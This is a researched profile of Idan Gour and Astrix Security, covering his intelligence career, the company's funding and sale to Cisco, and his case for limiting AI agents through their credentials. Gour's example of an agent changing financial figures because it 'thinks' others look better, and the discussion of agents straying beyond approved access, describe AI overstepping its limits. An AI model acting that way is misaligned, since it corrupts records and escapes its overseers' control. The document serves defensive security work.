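# Idan Gour: from Israeli military intelligence to co-founding Astrix Security

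## Gour's military service and early career

Idan Gour is an Israeli security engineer who spent about ten years in Israeli military intelligence, including time in Unit 8200, its signals-intelligence arm. He then worked at Deep Instinct, which uses neural networks to detect malicious files. In 2021, he and Alon Jackson, a friend from the unit, founded Astrix Security, which tracks the credentials software uses to access other software. Cisco bought Astrix in 2026.

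Gour's specialty was fairly obscure until AI agents arrived. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions in other systems. To read a customer record or send an email, it needs permission from the system that holds the record or mailbox, which it gets through the same keys and tokens that ordinary programs have used for years. An organisation can have thousands of agents with access to sensitive systems, Jackson said in an interview quoted in Globes' *Cisco in talks to buy Astrix Security* (2026). When Cisco announced the purchase, its head of security, Peter Bailey, wrote that agents were "now using (and abusing)" these credentials, according to Globes' *Cisco to acquire Israeli co Astrix Security* (2026). Gartner's *Cisco’s Astrix Acquisition Validates the Criticality of Identity Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly called the deal a sign that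 control over software identities was moving to the centre of AI security. Jackson and Bailey were both promoting a product, and Gartner sells advice on the subject, so their enthusiasm needs some discounting, but agents do need these credentials to work in other systems.

### Accounts that belong to software

Suppose a company's IT administrator wants a calendar app to read staff mail, so that it can turn invitations into appointments. The administrator clicks a button in the app and lands on the mail provider's own approval page, which lists the access that the app wants: say, permission to read every mailbox in the company. The administrator agrees. The mail provider then issues the app an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one application act in another, usually within set limits. The app never learns anybody's password. It stores the token and presents it each time it fetches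 mail. (In practice there are often two strings, a short-lived one that opens the mailbox and a longer-lived one that the app trades for a fresh copy when the first expires.)

A year later the administrator resigns, and the company closes their account and takes back the laptop. The calendar app still reads mail, because the administrator approved it for the whole company and nobody has withdrawn the approval, which quite possibly nobody remembers. If thieves break into the app maker's servers and copy the token, they can read the company's mail too, without a password or a code from a phone. Company-wide approvals tend to stay in force after the people who gave them leave. If an ordinary employee had connected only their own mailbox, closing their account would usually have cut the app off.

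Security specialists call the app's credential in the mail system a non-human identity (NHI), meaning an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. OAuth tokens are one kind. An API key is a cruder kind, a string that lets whoever holds it use a service's programming interface, often with no expiry date. A service account is one created for a program, such as a nightly backup job. Astrix Security's biography of Gour, *Idan Gour*, also includes AI agents themselves among NHIs.

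In *Bridging the AI Security Gap*, a Cyber Sentries podcast interview from late 2025, Gour said that companies had known about "technical accounts" and service accounts for many years and had managed them by hand, if at all. Part of the reason is that an employee's hiring and departure prompt the IT department to open and close an account, but no similar events occur for a backup job.

### Unit 8200

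Every biography of Gour features Unit 8200 prominently. The unit intercepts communications, breaks codes and analyses the results. The Israel Defense Forces' web page *Military Intelligence Directorate* (2021) lists it as the largest of the directorate's three main units and its main gatherer of information. Reuters' *Factbox-What is Israel's secretive cyber warfare unit 8200?* compares it to America's National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ. The unit also attacks computer systems and defends against such attacks. The best-known operation that outsiders attribute to it is Stuxnet, the virus that disabled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant.

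Sean Cordey, a researcher at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, compiled most of the public information about the unit in *The Israeli Unit 8200* (2019). He puts its staff at between 5,000 and 10,000, roughly 80 per cent of the directorate's manpower. He traces its present form to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria invaded and the unit gave the army only a few hours' warning. Afterwards, the military split the unit into small teams and told them to find quick technical answers to specific intelligence problems. It also gave the unit more money and first choice of each year's recruits. Israel no longer wanted to depend on foreign technology companies, so the unit developed technology in-house. After officers dismissed warning signs that junior soldiers had spotted, the unit also came to expect soldiers to question their superiors, which it had previously only tolerated.

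The unit's recruitment and working methods help explain why its veterans go on to found companies. Recruits arrive at about eighteen, after psychometric tests and interviews that select above all for the ability to learn fast. The unit assembles teams by skill more than by rank, and its engineers often work directly with the intelligence officers who will use what they build, much as a young company works with its first customers. Cordey also points to the trust between former members, which helps when they need a co-founder or an early investor. Fortune (2026) describes how Assaf Rappaport, later a founder of the security company Wiz, recruited the teenage Yevgeny Dibrov into his military intelligence unit and became his commander. Dibrov, who went on to co-found Armis, would bring a business newspaper in the morning, and the two would argue about companies. Fortune (2023) calls this overall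 pattern a "military-industrial cyber pipeline".

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the service itself. A unit that gets first choice of a country's eighteen-year-olds would probably produce many founders even if it taught them very little. The unit's reputation is also self-reinforcing. Cordey found that the prospect of a technology career was one of the main reasons recruits wanted to join, and a newspaper headline like *The Army's MIT, CalTech and Harvard All Rolled Into One* (Orpaz, 2014) can only add to that appeal.

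The unit has also drawn criticism. Reuters reports that 43 reservists signed an open letter in 2014 condemning its surveillance of Palestinians who had no part in violence. The unit's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 damaged its standing, and its commander announced his resignation in September 2024.

According to Cordey, Unit 8200 includes translators, people who monitor foreign newspapers and social media, hardware engineers and hackers, and neighbouring teams often don't know what each other are doing. "Served in 8200" in a founder's biography could describe any of these jobs. Cordey also notes that the sources on the unit are poor. Much of the writing about it consists of interviews with former members, and he warns that nobody can guarantee that the public record is true. For one statement of the unit's mission, he had to rely on an investment firm that raises money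 for Israeli start-ups, many of them founded by veterans of the unit.

### Gour's ten years in intelligence

The most specific account of Gour's service comes from ICON, a Silicon Valley network for Israeli founders that lists him among the participants in its SV101 programme. According to ICON's *Astrix Security*, Gour spent ten years "at 8200 and IDI" in research and development, cyber operations and analysis, in roles ranging from hands-on work to management. The entry also lists a master's degree in computer science but does not name the university. It says he had "recently left" Deep Instinct, so it probably dates from around 2021, when Astrix was new.

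ICON doesn't spell out "IDI", so any reading is a guess. It most likely stands for Israeli Defence Intelligence, which Powerbase's wiki page *Aman* gives as one of the English names for the Military Intelligence Directorate, Unit 8200's parent body. That reading fits the jobs on the list. If it is right, Gour may have spent part of the decade elsewhere in the directorate, since a writer who meant only Unit 8200 would have had little reason to add the parent body. ICON's separate entry for Jackson mentions only 8200.

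Israeli men serve roughly three years as conscripts. Gour served for ten, so he must have stayed on as a professional, long enough to move from doing the work to managing it.

SecureWorld's *Idan Gour*, a later and more flattering speaker biography for a series of security conferences, calls him a leader in the unit's "elite class" and says that his offensive and defensive experience gives him an attacker's point of view. The claim of offensive work is compatible with ICON's "cyber operations", though ICON doesn't specify whether those operations were attacks, defence or both. "Elite class" could refer to a particular group inside the unit or simply be a compliment to the unit as a whole. Astrix Security's own site mentions only "strategic roles", a phrase too vague to show what he did.

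None of these biographies includes dates, a rank or the name of a project. The unit's secrecy may explain this. A 2012 article from the newspaper *Israel Hayom*, which the CIA keeps in its public reading room, describes the "rigid secrecy" that the unit's soldiers maintain during and after their service. Gour told Cyber Sentries that he left his previous job around the start of 2021, and Jackson has spoken of "a few years" between the army and Astrix. Ten years of service would then have run roughly from the second half of the 2000s to the second half of the 2010s.

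Two Israeli business newspapers, Globes and Calcalist, say both founders served in Unit 8200, but neither gives a source, and business reporters commonly take such details from the company. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so agreement between a conference page and a company page is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, there is no good reason to doubt that Gour served in the unit, since many people in his industry also served there and a false claim would be risky. The only sources for his seniority and the content of his work there are Gour himself and his company.

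The pages also give different titles for Gour. SecureWorld and Astrix Security list him as chief technology officer, while Cyber Sentries and Globes list him as president. The simplest explanation is that he changed jobs within the company and nobody updated the older text. The Astrix page shows the old title directly above his article about joining Cisco.

### Deep Instinct

Gour's only known job between the military and Astrix was at Deep Instinct, an Israeli company that sells protection against malicious software. Traditional antivirus programs compare each file with a list of known threats, so they often miss new ones. Deep Instinct trains a neural network on large collections of harmful and harmless files, then installs it on customers' computers, where it classifies unfamiliar files before they can run.

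Accounts of what Gour did there differ. ICON describes him as a "low level developer & PM", while SecureWorld says he "led software development". In programming, "low level" refers to code that works close to the operating system or hardware, rather than to rank. Writing it is demanding, and security products that run on customers' machines depend on it. "PM" could stand for product manager or project manager, and either might involve directing other developers. So the two descriptions could refer to the same job, with SecureWorld's somewhat exaggerated. They could not both be right if SecureWorld meant that Gour ran software development for the whole company, because nobody would describe that position as developer and PM.

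ICON's version is more trustworthy because it dates from soon after Gour left and is more specific than promotional writing usually is. The company's page mentions only "positions at Deep Instinct", which doesn't support the grander version.

After Gour left, Deep Instinct raised $62 million from BlackRock and Chrysalis in 2022, changed its chief executive, cut 46 of its roughly 300 jobs in 2023 and laid off another 20 people in 2025, according to headlines in Calcalist's *Deep Instinct*.

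The job contrasts with Gour's later work. Deep Instinct's product looks for harmful files, but an intruder with a stolen OAuth token may not need one. The mail provider receives permitted requests made with a valid token, much as it did when only the calendar app was using it. Protection that examines files on laptops then has little to detect.

### Alon Jackson

Jackson, who became Astrix's chief executive, took a similar route. He told the business site Pulse 2.0 in an interview, *Astrix Security*, that he had been a major in Unit 8200, had headed its "cloud initiatives" and had led more than 100 people. He then joined Argus, which protects cars from hackers and now belongs to the German parts maker Continental. Jackson said he "hacked into cars" there as head of research and development. He too has a master's degree in computer science, and Dark Reading's *Alon Jackson* gives his specialism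 as cryptography.

Jackson's record shows how imprecise these biographies can be, even when the subject is more forthcoming than Gour. Jackson told Pulse 2.0 that he served for more than eight years, then a moment later said "almost a decade". ICON says eleven years, and Dark Reading says more than eleven. The shorter figure may leave out about three years of conscript service, which would bring the total to eleven, but Jackson hasn't said so. Accounts of his posts also differ. ICON says he finished as head of the unit's cloud operations department, while Dark Reading says he led a cloud security division and headed a research and development department. He could have held all of those posts over eleven years, but these accounts don't make clear whether he ran the unit's cloud systems or protected them.

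Jackson says he and Gour became friends in the unit and talked there about starting a security company. They decided they needed private-sector experience first, so Jackson went to Argus and Gour to Deep Instinct. When they left those jobs at the turn of 2021, they had not yet decided what the company would secure.

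## How Astrix was founded, funded and sold

Before founding Astrix, Gour and Jackson spent almost eight months interviewing nearly 150 security managers, practitioners and researchers, Gour told Cyber Sentries. He recalled that companies were connecting more and more of their software but had forgotten about the tokens and accounts that made the connections work. The two saw room for a business that would let companies keep the connections while reducing the risk. They started out in a modest flat in the Florentin neighbourhood of south Tel Aviv, according to Globes.

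Gour gave this account four years later, and founders tend to remember their research as leading directly to the product they ended up selling, but the dates are consistent with it. In February 2022, Calcalist's *Astrix Security receives $15 million Seed round to secure third-party applications* reported that the pair had founded the company six months earlier, which would be about August 2021, some eight months after they left their jobs. Investors were generous in 2021, but Jackson says in an interview on the company's site, Astrix Security's *Securing the Future of AI Agents*, that he and Gour didn't want to raise money on hype and were looking for a problem worth five to ten years of their lives.

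### The seed round and the first pitch

Astrix launched publicly on 23 February 2022 with $15 million in seed funding. Bessemer Venture Partners and F2 Capital led the round, and Venrock and more than 20 individual investors from the security industry also invested. According to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli access management startup Astrix Security launches with $15M in funding* (2022), the company was selling "app-integration access management" and claimed to be the first to offer it.

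Astrix listed every outside app with access to a customer's main business systems and assessed how much damage each could do. It then watched for changes and suspicious behaviour, and helped the security team cut off unwanted connections. The forgotten calendar app from the previous section would have appeared on the list, along with its permission to read everybody's mail. Jackson argued that plenty of products controlled what employees could reach, but none did the same for apps. The argument was well timed because, as Gour recalls, companies were then worried about supply-chain attacks, in which intruders break into a supplier to get at its customers.

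Both launch reports discuss remote work, automation and tools that let employees build workflows without writing code, but neither mentions AI agents. Later descriptions credit the founders with more foresight than this suggests. In 2026 Globes counted them among the first to spot the trend towards what are now called AI agents, and Menlo Ventures' *The Next Identity Crisis Is Non-Human* (2024), written by an investor, says that they "foresaw the explosive growth" of the field. Jackson's own account is more modest and fits the 2022 pitch better. He told Globes in April 2025 that they knew automation and connectivity were growing and saw that attackers could exploit this, but couldn't have imagined how fast AI would spread through companies.

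### The name "non-human identity"

By Gour's account, Astrix outgrew that pitch as customers found the product useful for credentials unrelated to outside suppliers. The head of security at one of its design partners (companies that try an early product and help shape it) complained that Astrix was failing to explain its value. He didn't know what to call it either, and Gour remembered him saying, with some irritation, "Maybe call it non-person, maybe call it non-human."

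The anecdote is believable, partly because it gives the credit to somebody else. Gour says Astrix first presented the idea of securing non-human identities on 24 April 2023 at the RSA Conference's Innovation Sandbox, a contest for security start-ups in San Francisco, where it was one of ten finalists. Astrix had already used the phrase a month earlier in an announcement by its head of marketing, Dana Katz, *Astrix Security Named a Finalist for RSA Conference 2023 Innovation Sandbox* (2023), so the idea was public before the contest. Gour openly acknowledges a commercial motive, saying that start-ups need to look different from one another and that the new name helped.

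NHI Management Group's *Understanding Astrix* credits the company with coining "non-human identity" at the contest, after it had tried "3rd-party integration access controls" and "App-to-App security". Astrix did not coin the phrase, which is in the title of Writz's *Non-Human Identities Will Be Just as Important as Human Identities in 2021* (2020), a set of predictions by an executive at the identity company ForgeRock. In February 2021, when Gour and Jackson had barely begun their interviews, the research firm Forrester broadcast *How To Secure And Govern Non-Human Identities* (2021), a webinar by its analyst Sean Ryan.

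In Astrix's defence, Forrester defined non-human identities differently. Software Strategies Blog (2021) summarises Forrester's definition as software bots, physical robots and internet-connected devices, which includes factory machines and medical robots, while Astrix's covers API keys, OAuth tokens and service accounts. Even so, by October 2021 Security Boulevard's *Non-Human Identities Sprawl Challenges Security* (2021) was relaying Forrester's advice on orphaned accounts, excessive access and key management, which is very close to what Astrix later sold.

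Gour and Jackson's own claim is more modest and easier to defend. In their post on the sale, *A New Chapter* (2026), they wrote that they had "defined a category", meaning a type of product that companies shop for and analysts compare. Astrix was early in selling a product dedicated to these credentials, and it probably helped to popularise the term, which it had borrowed.

### Series A

Two months after the contest, on 28 June 2023, Astrix announced a Series A round of $25 million. The American venture capital firm CRV led the round, and Bessemer and F2 invested again. Astrix's researchers had recently found GhostToken, a serious and previously unknown flaw in Google's cloud platform. Jackson says investors at this stage cared less about revenue than about a strong team, signs of demand and a clear idea of the category. By then Astrix had a working product and had signed its first customers,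 according to the interview on Astrix Security's site. SiliconANGLE had reported sixteen months earlier that Astrix had large enterprise customers, though some of those may have been design partners.

The announcement, Katz's *Astrix Security Raises $25M in Series A Funding* (2023), came out while the company was changing its pitch. It opened with non-human identities, but the standard company description at the bottom was still about defending "cloud-first companies" against supply-chain attacks. Katz mentioned generative AI mainly as a reason employees were connecting more outside apps, and wrote, without naming a source, that downloads of AI-powered apps had risen by 1,506 per cent in a year. By the next round, the standard description led with non-human identities. Later, Astrix's company page gave its mission as enabling "secure AI agent adoption".

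In about four years, Astrix went from selling security for apps to selling it for identities and then for agents. The product expanded as the marketing changed. Menlo Ventures' *Congratulations to Astrix Security on Their Anticipated Acquisition by Cisco* (2026), an investor's account, describes how Astrix expanded from online business apps to cloud services and customers' own servers, then in early 2026 launched a platform that finds AI agents and monitors them as they run. But the core of the product hardly changed. Astrix still found credentials, worked out what each one allowed and helped customers withdraw the access they didn't need. This continuity is probably why it could move into AI agents so quickly.

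### Series B and Anthropic's part in it

On 10 December 2024, Astrix announced that it had raised a further $45 million. Menlo Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, led the round. Bessemer, CRV and F2 also took part, as did Workday Ventures, the investment arm of the human-resources software company Workday.

Globes singled out another new investor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Calcalist's *Astrix Security nets $45M Series B led by Menlo and Anthropic* named it as joint leader of the round, and Jackson told Globes the following April that Anthropic was "one of our major investors". The companies' announcements support a weaker claim. Katz (2024), in *Astrix Raises $45M Series B to Redefine Identity Security*, wrote that Menlo led the round "through their Anthology Fund", a $100 million initiative that Menlo had launched with Anthropic that year. Menlo wrote that it led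 the round, "including an investment from the Anthology Fund". By that wording, the fund supplied only part of the money, and neither company disclosed how much.

Neither announcement shows that Anthropic invested its own cash or held Astrix shares in its own name. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, so it had its own reasons to bring the two together. Anthropic is best described as having backed Astrix indirectly, through a fund it ran with Menlo. The connection was still useful to Astrix, which wanted to sell security for AI agents, and Jackson called it "a very big strategic partnership". It isn't a technical endorsement, because an investment shows only that the investor expected the company to do well.

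Workday was a customer before it invested in Astrix, which suggests that it liked the product. But its involvement should also be discounted somewhat, because investing gave it a financial interest in Astrix's success, and it was the customer that Astrix and the press named most often.

The three rounds add up to $85 million, the total Astrix gave. In 2026, Globes put the total at $91 million and said that two investors missing from Astrix's announcement, the Ariely Group and Elron Ventures, had joined the last round. The extra $6 million may have come from them after the announcement, but this is a guess. The "almost $40 million" that Astrix reported in 2023 covers only the first two rounds.

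### Growth

Nearly all the figures for Astrix's growth come from the company or its investors, some of them through reporters. Calcalist's *Astrix raises $25 million Series A to secure non-human app-to-app connections* gives the earliest headcount.

| Date | Employees | Growth reported | Customers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Not given | None | None, but said to include firms in finance, travel, human resources and the car industry |
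| June 2023 | About 30 | Headcount doubled | Figma, Priceline, Bloomreach, Rapyd |
| December 2024 | 80 | Revenue up fivefold since Series A | Workday, NetApp, Priceline, Figma |
| April 2025 | About 100 | Number of customers tripled in a year | Workday |
| April–May 2026 | About 130 | Larger deals | Workday, HubSpot, Mercury, Figma |

The revenue figure is the hardest to interpret because Astrix didn't disclose its revenue, and a young company can grow fivefold from very little. Headcount is more reliable, though it mostly shows how fast a company is spending its investors' money. In April 2025 Jackson said he aimed to triple the number of customers again over the following year, but neither Globes nor Menlo reported in 2026 whether Astrix had done so.

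Jackson wanted Astrix to become "the Okta of AI agents" within five to ten years. Okta is an American company whose software manages employees' logins. When the Series B closed, Jackson told Calcalist that Astrix hadn't raised the money to sell itself "within a year or two".

### From chief technology officer to president

Gour was chief technology officer in reports of all three funding rounds, and Globes still gave him that title at the end of April 2025. Cyber Sentries introduced him as president later that year. He mentions an attack involving the software company Gainsight "just last week", so the conversation was recorded around the end of November 2025. Astrix's company page also lists him as president. He therefore changed roles between May and November 2025.

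Astrix does not seem to have announced the change, and the reason for it is unknown. Gour's author page, which still has the old title, describes him as leading the engineering roadmap and threat research, so those were presumably his duties as chief technology officer. There is no comparable description of the president's job. Founders who become president often hand over day-to-day engineering and spend more time with customers and partners. Gour's podcast comments about advising customers and pressing AI vendors to add security controls fit that pattern, but a chief technology officer could have made them too.

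### The sale to Cisco

Reports of a sale reached the Israeli press in April 2026, sixteen months after the Series B. The American technology publication The Information had reported that the networking company Cisco was in talks to buy Astrix for at least $250 million. Globes gave the top of the price range as $300 million, while CRN's *Cisco To Acquire Astrix To Boost Identity Security For AI Agents* gave it as $350 million.

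Cisco announced the deal on 4 May without naming a price. The same day, Calcalist reported in *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* that it had learned the final price was about $400 million. Many others have repeated this figure. *Does Cisco Put an Astrix on the Agentic Identity Race?* (Montenegro, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, stated it as fact the next day, and a Hebrew-language Globes interview with Jackson (2026) put it in the headline in June. They may all be relying on Calcalist, so their agreement adds little evidence that the figure is correct.

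The data company PitchBook estimated that the Series B valued Astrix at $192 million, according to Globes. The reported prices of $250 million, $300 million and $400 million are about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1 times that. (Globes calculated a premium of "about $50-150 million" for the $250 million to $300 million range, but its own figures give $58 million to $108 million.) It isn't clear whether the $192 million includes the $45 million Astrix raised in that round. If it doesn't, the company was worth $237 million after the round, and the ratios fall to between 1.1 and 1.7. The reported prices are about 2.9 to 4.7 times the $85 million invested in Astrix.

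Cisco's accounts provide a partial check on the price. Cisco (2026) reported spending $470 million on acquisitions in the quarter that ended on 25 July, when it completed two: Astrix and Galileo, whose software monitors AI systems. If Cisco paid $400 million in cash for Astrix, about $70 million was left for Galileo. That is possible, but a lower price for Astrix would fit the accounts equally well. The $470 million leaves out any cash the two companies already held, and it wouldn't include payment in Cisco shares or money due later. At most, it makes a price far above $400 million look unlikely. Calcalist's figure is the best available, mainly because it is the only one reported as a final price, while The Information was describing talks still under way.

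Cisco announced its "intent to acquire" Astrix in a statement by its head of security, Peter Bailey, but Calcalist reported on 4 May that Cisco had announced the "completion" of the purchase. The deal closed between 4 May and 25 July, and Astrix now describes itself as part of Cisco in a banner on its website.

Bailey planned to build Astrix's technology into the products that Cisco's customers already use to check logins and control access, and to feed its information about agents into Splunk, Cisco's system for collecting and searching security records. Gour and Jackson said they sold the company for scale and reach. They told customers that nothing would change for the time being.

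Astrix was sold seventeen months after the Series B, which is what Jackson had said the money wasn't for. He may well have meant it at the time. The market was changing quickly, and large companies were entering it through acquisitions. Montenegro lists Palo Alto Networks' purchase of CyberArk and recent acquisitions by CrowdStrike and Check Point. CrowdStrike's purchases included SGNL, another identity-security start-up. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were adding controls for AI agents to their own platforms. Mitch Ashley, also of Futurum, wrote more bluntly in Security Boulevard's *Cisco Fortifies AI Defenses with Acquisition of Astrix Security* (2026) that companies selling only non-human identity security "face a closing window". Futurum does paid work for technology companies, and both analysts were commenting within weeks of the deal, but later events have been consistent with their view.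 For example, IBM bought AuthMind, which monitors what AI agents do with their credentials, in November 2026.

If Ashley is right, the category that Gour and Jackson say they defined lasted only about three years as a separate business. Selling in 2026 would then have been sensible, even for much less than a future "Okta of AI agents" might have fetched.

Gour's position at Cisco is unclear. Bailey praised Astrix's "world-class team" and welcomed it to Cisco, but didn't name either founder or say what roles they would have.

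## Gour's argument for securing AI agents through their credentials

Agents reach other systems through credentials, so Gour argues that a company that wants to limit what its agents can do should begin by finding those credentials and reducing the access each one gives. An agent with a read-only credential, for example, can't change a customer record, whatever its language model produces. "To secure agents, you must start with access," Gour said in Katz's *Meet Astrix’s AI Agent Control Plane (ACP)* (2025), the announcement of Astrix's main product for agents.

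One gap in the argument is that an agent running on a laptop can often read or delete files with the rights of whoever is logged in, without a key of its own. But the systems companies worry about most, such as customer databases and accounts, generally require a credential. Gour also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Astrix sells something for every step he recommends. In the same announcement, he called the company "uniquely positioned" to secure agents.

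### From CircleCI to AI agents

Gour was giving much the same advice before most companies had AI agents. In January 2023 CircleCI, a service that builds and tests its customers' code, warned that intruders might have stolen the keys customers had given it. A day later, in *CircleCI Security Alert*, Gour (2023) told customers to find every connection between CircleCI and their own systems and replace the secrets it used. He warned that this would be tedious, because employees usually set up such connections without involving the security team. It also required care, because revoking a key that CircleCI still used would interrupt the customer's software releases.

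CircleCI's later account of the attack fit Gour's argument. Gour (2023) explained in *The CircleCI breach* that malware had got past the antivirus program on an engineer's computer and stolen a session token, the string that keeps a person logged in. Such a token works even if the account requires a code from a phone, because the person has already entered the code. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for live systems, so the intruders could create them too, and they copied customers' keys. Gour advised companies to list their connections, remove the ones nobody needed, limit the rest, replace secrets often and watch for unusual token use.

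He turned to generative AI a year later, in *Practical Ways to Combat Generative AI Security Risks* (2024), and by December 2024 he was talking about agents. "Identity is behavior," he told an interviewer at the New York Stock Exchange (Tate, 2024, *Astrix’s Series B Funding*). The following week, in *How Astrix Will Use Series B Funding to Transform Identity Security* (2024), he called agents virtual "employees" and argued that looking after secrets was not enough without understanding how the accounts behaved. This makes sense at least for theft, because a stolen token is still valid. The only sign of trouble may be a change in behavior, such as when an account that normally copies files at night starts downloading customer records at noon.

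When they announced the sale to Cisco in May 2026, Jackson and Gour wrote that companies adopting agents relied on "the exact same credentials we've been securing from day one". The credentials are the same, but Gour's critics disagree with him about whether agents use them the way older programs did.

### An agent with access to the accounts

Gour's clearest example, from his interview with Cyber Sentries, is a publicly traded company, which has to keep its financial reporting accurate. He said its agents therefore need auditing just as its staff do, and must not be able to change the figures because they "think" other figures look better.

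Suppose the finance team wants an agent to write a monthly summary of results. The quickest way for a developer to let the agent read the ledger is to give it an existing key, which may well permit changes too. One month the agent misreads a duplicate invoice and wrongly changes the entry. The accounting system accepts the change because the key allows it, but would have refused it if the key were read-only.

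A separate key also helps the auditors. If the agent borrows the developer's credentials, the ledger's log will show the developer making the change. Davé (2025) also notes in *What Kind of Identity Should Your AI Agent Have?* that when an agent acts under a person's identity, investigators may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the person's.

The example works because an agent can summarize the ledger without being able to edit it. An agent that books invoices does need to edit it, and a key that permits correct entries also permits wrong ones. Even the read-only agent could put a false figure in its summary, and somebody might then copy that figure into a published report.

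### Discover, Secure, Deploy

Astrix organizes its advice and products under the slogan "Discover–Secure–Deploy". Gour told Cyber Sentries that no single framework for securing agents existed and that the slogan was an attempt to work from first principles.

Discovery means listing every agent and the keys, tokens and service accounts it uses. Katz (2025), in *How a Major Enterprise Implemented a Control Plane Layer for AI Agents*, describes a customer that gave 200 developers licences for three AI platforms. In six weeks they built about 400 GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, and the company's security chief could not say what these had access to. Astrix found that any user could open about a quarter of the agents and that a tenth had direct connections to outside systems. One developer had connected a GPT to a company database using a credential meant for internal use, which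 exposed personal data to ChatGPT. Katz doesn't name the customer, so outsiders can't check the figures. Gour also describes companies that said they had no agents until Astrix found some.

At the "secure" stage, the customer removes access that an agent doesn't need, fixes risky settings and investigates unusual activity, much as Astrix's earlier customers did with ordinary apps.

Astrix launched the Agent Control Plane, its product for deploying agents, in September 2025. A security administrator writes a permission profile for a type of work, such as reading from one sales database, and a developer launching an agent picks an approved profile. According to Astrix's *Deploy secure-by-design AI agents*, the agent receives a token that covers only the access in the profile and expires automatically. Administrators can also tie the access to particular network addresses or teams. In a longer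 product description, Astrix says the token lasts minutes or hours and developers can request one through an API or the command line. The new agent appears in the customer's inventory with its policy attached, and the security team gets an alert if the agent departs from its approved access pattern.

Stealing one of these tokens gives a thief less access, for less time, than stealing a permanent key. Expiry protects less against the agent itself, which can do a lot of damage in ten minutes and can usually get a new token for its next task.

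In March 2026 Astrix added rules for individual actions. When an agent is about to use a company system, Astrix checks who is using the agent, on which platform, and what it is trying to reach. It then allows, blocks, or flags the action. A flagged action goes ahead, but the security team sees a violation on the agent's record. In *Set and enforce access policy for AI agents*, Granot (2026) gives examples involving Cursor, a coding assistant. When a contractor's Cursor agent tries to fetch a document from Notion, where the company keeps its notes, Astrix stops the request before it leaves the laptop. Astrix allows a salesperson's agent to save a draft email to Notion. If a salesperson's agent connects to Sentry, which records software errors, Astrix lets it through and flags it.

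Astrix checks a customer's rules in order of priority and applies the first that matches. If none matches, a default rule flags the action, so an action that nobody foresaw will normally go ahead and the security team will learn about it afterwards. This is reasonable for a company that doesn't want to disrupt its staff, but unforeseen actions are the ones it would most want to block.

The check also has to run inside, or in front of, the software that the agent uses. Gour acknowledged a version of this problem when he said that customers of a ready-made agent platform are "stuck" if its maker hasn't supplied the controls they need. Companies that build their own agents can add more controls. He expects platform makers to charge extra for such features, as many online services already do for single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for multiple services.

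### When to start, and how strictly

Some companies told Gour that they would deal with security once their agents were part of a finished product. He called this "very wrong". He thinks the experimental phase may be the most dangerous, because employees are connecting agents to real systems without training or oversight. Choosing a supplier, writing policies and training staff also take months, so a company that waits until it feels the need will be late. Gour has a commercial interest in this advice, but the case of the 400 GPTs, if accurate, supports it because those developers were on a pilot.

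Gour thinks it is impractical for companies to apply the strictest controls to every agent. He suggests light controls for an agent that does minor work, with closer monitoring and tighter access as it becomes more important to the business. But an agent's importance can change without anyone deciding that it should. A harmless assistant becomes risky when an employee connects it to the payroll system, so companies have to keep the inventory current for the advice to work.

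### The survey of MCP servers

The main research behind Gour's recent statements is a survey of MCP servers, which are programs that give AI models access to tools or data sources through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. For example, an agent can read a company's code on GitHub by sending a request to a GitHub MCP server, which holds a GitHub credential and passes the request on to GitHub.

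In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Astrix security researcher Tal Skverer (2025) describes how the team collected 5,205 software repositories from GitHub to find out what kinds of credentials these servers use. GitHub's search returns only the first 1,000 results for any query, so the team ran many narrow searches and took the most popular results from each. It downloaded every repository's README file, which explains how to install and use the software, and had a language model classify the contents.

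About 88 per cent of the servers needed credentials. Some 53 per cent used static ones, meaning long-lived API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5 per cent used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79 per cent took them from environment variables, which are values a program receives when it starts.

The sample is smaller than the post's title suggests, because about 30 per cent of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers. The percentages therefore probably describe some 3,700 servers rather than 5,200. The language model couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4 per cent of servers, and Skverer warns that it probably made mistakes even on the simpler question of whether a server needed one. Nobody on the team examined the servers' code. Because the survey counts repositories, a server that thousands of companies run carries the same weight as one that nobody has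 installed.

Gour went further on the podcast, saying that about 90 per cent of MCP servers need credentials and that the majority of those use "hard coded" ones. The survey supports the claim that the majority use static credentials, since 53 out of 88 is about 60 per cent, but it does not show that they are hard-coded. A hard-coded credential is written into a file, while a static key can also be kept in a secrets vault, a service that stores credentials centrally and hands them out on request. The figure of 79 per cent does not show hard-coding either, because an environment variable can get its value from a plain file or from a vault. Astrix's own remedy, described below, delivers secrets through environment variables.

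Gour may still be right about what people do in practice. In April 2025 the security consultancy Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that the official MCP servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps took credentials from settings that often came from an ordinary configuration file. On a Mac, every user and program on the computer could read the file that Anthropic's Claude Desktop used for this. Trail of Bits gave these as examples and didn't estimate how common the problem was. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, later counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and partly blamed documentation that tells users to put them there. That count is direct evidence of hard-coding on a large scale, though it doesn't show what share of servers is affected.

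Academic researchers published larger and more careful counts in 2026, but most didn't measure the same thing as Skverer. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55 per cent let anybody use their tools without logging in, 29 per cent relied on a static token or key, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. These figures describe how the agent's software logs in to the MCP server, whereas Skverer's figure was about the credential the server uses to reach GitHub or a database. The higher share of OAuth therefore doesn't show that his figure was wrong, or that practice improved in the months between the two counts.

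The difference also matters for Gour's argument. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave strangers access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. A company could keep that server's own credentials in a secure vault and still expose the records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a worse group of servers. Of the 414 tested, 380 lacked OAuth, and many in a wider pool of 640 offered tools for running commands on the host computer without a login.

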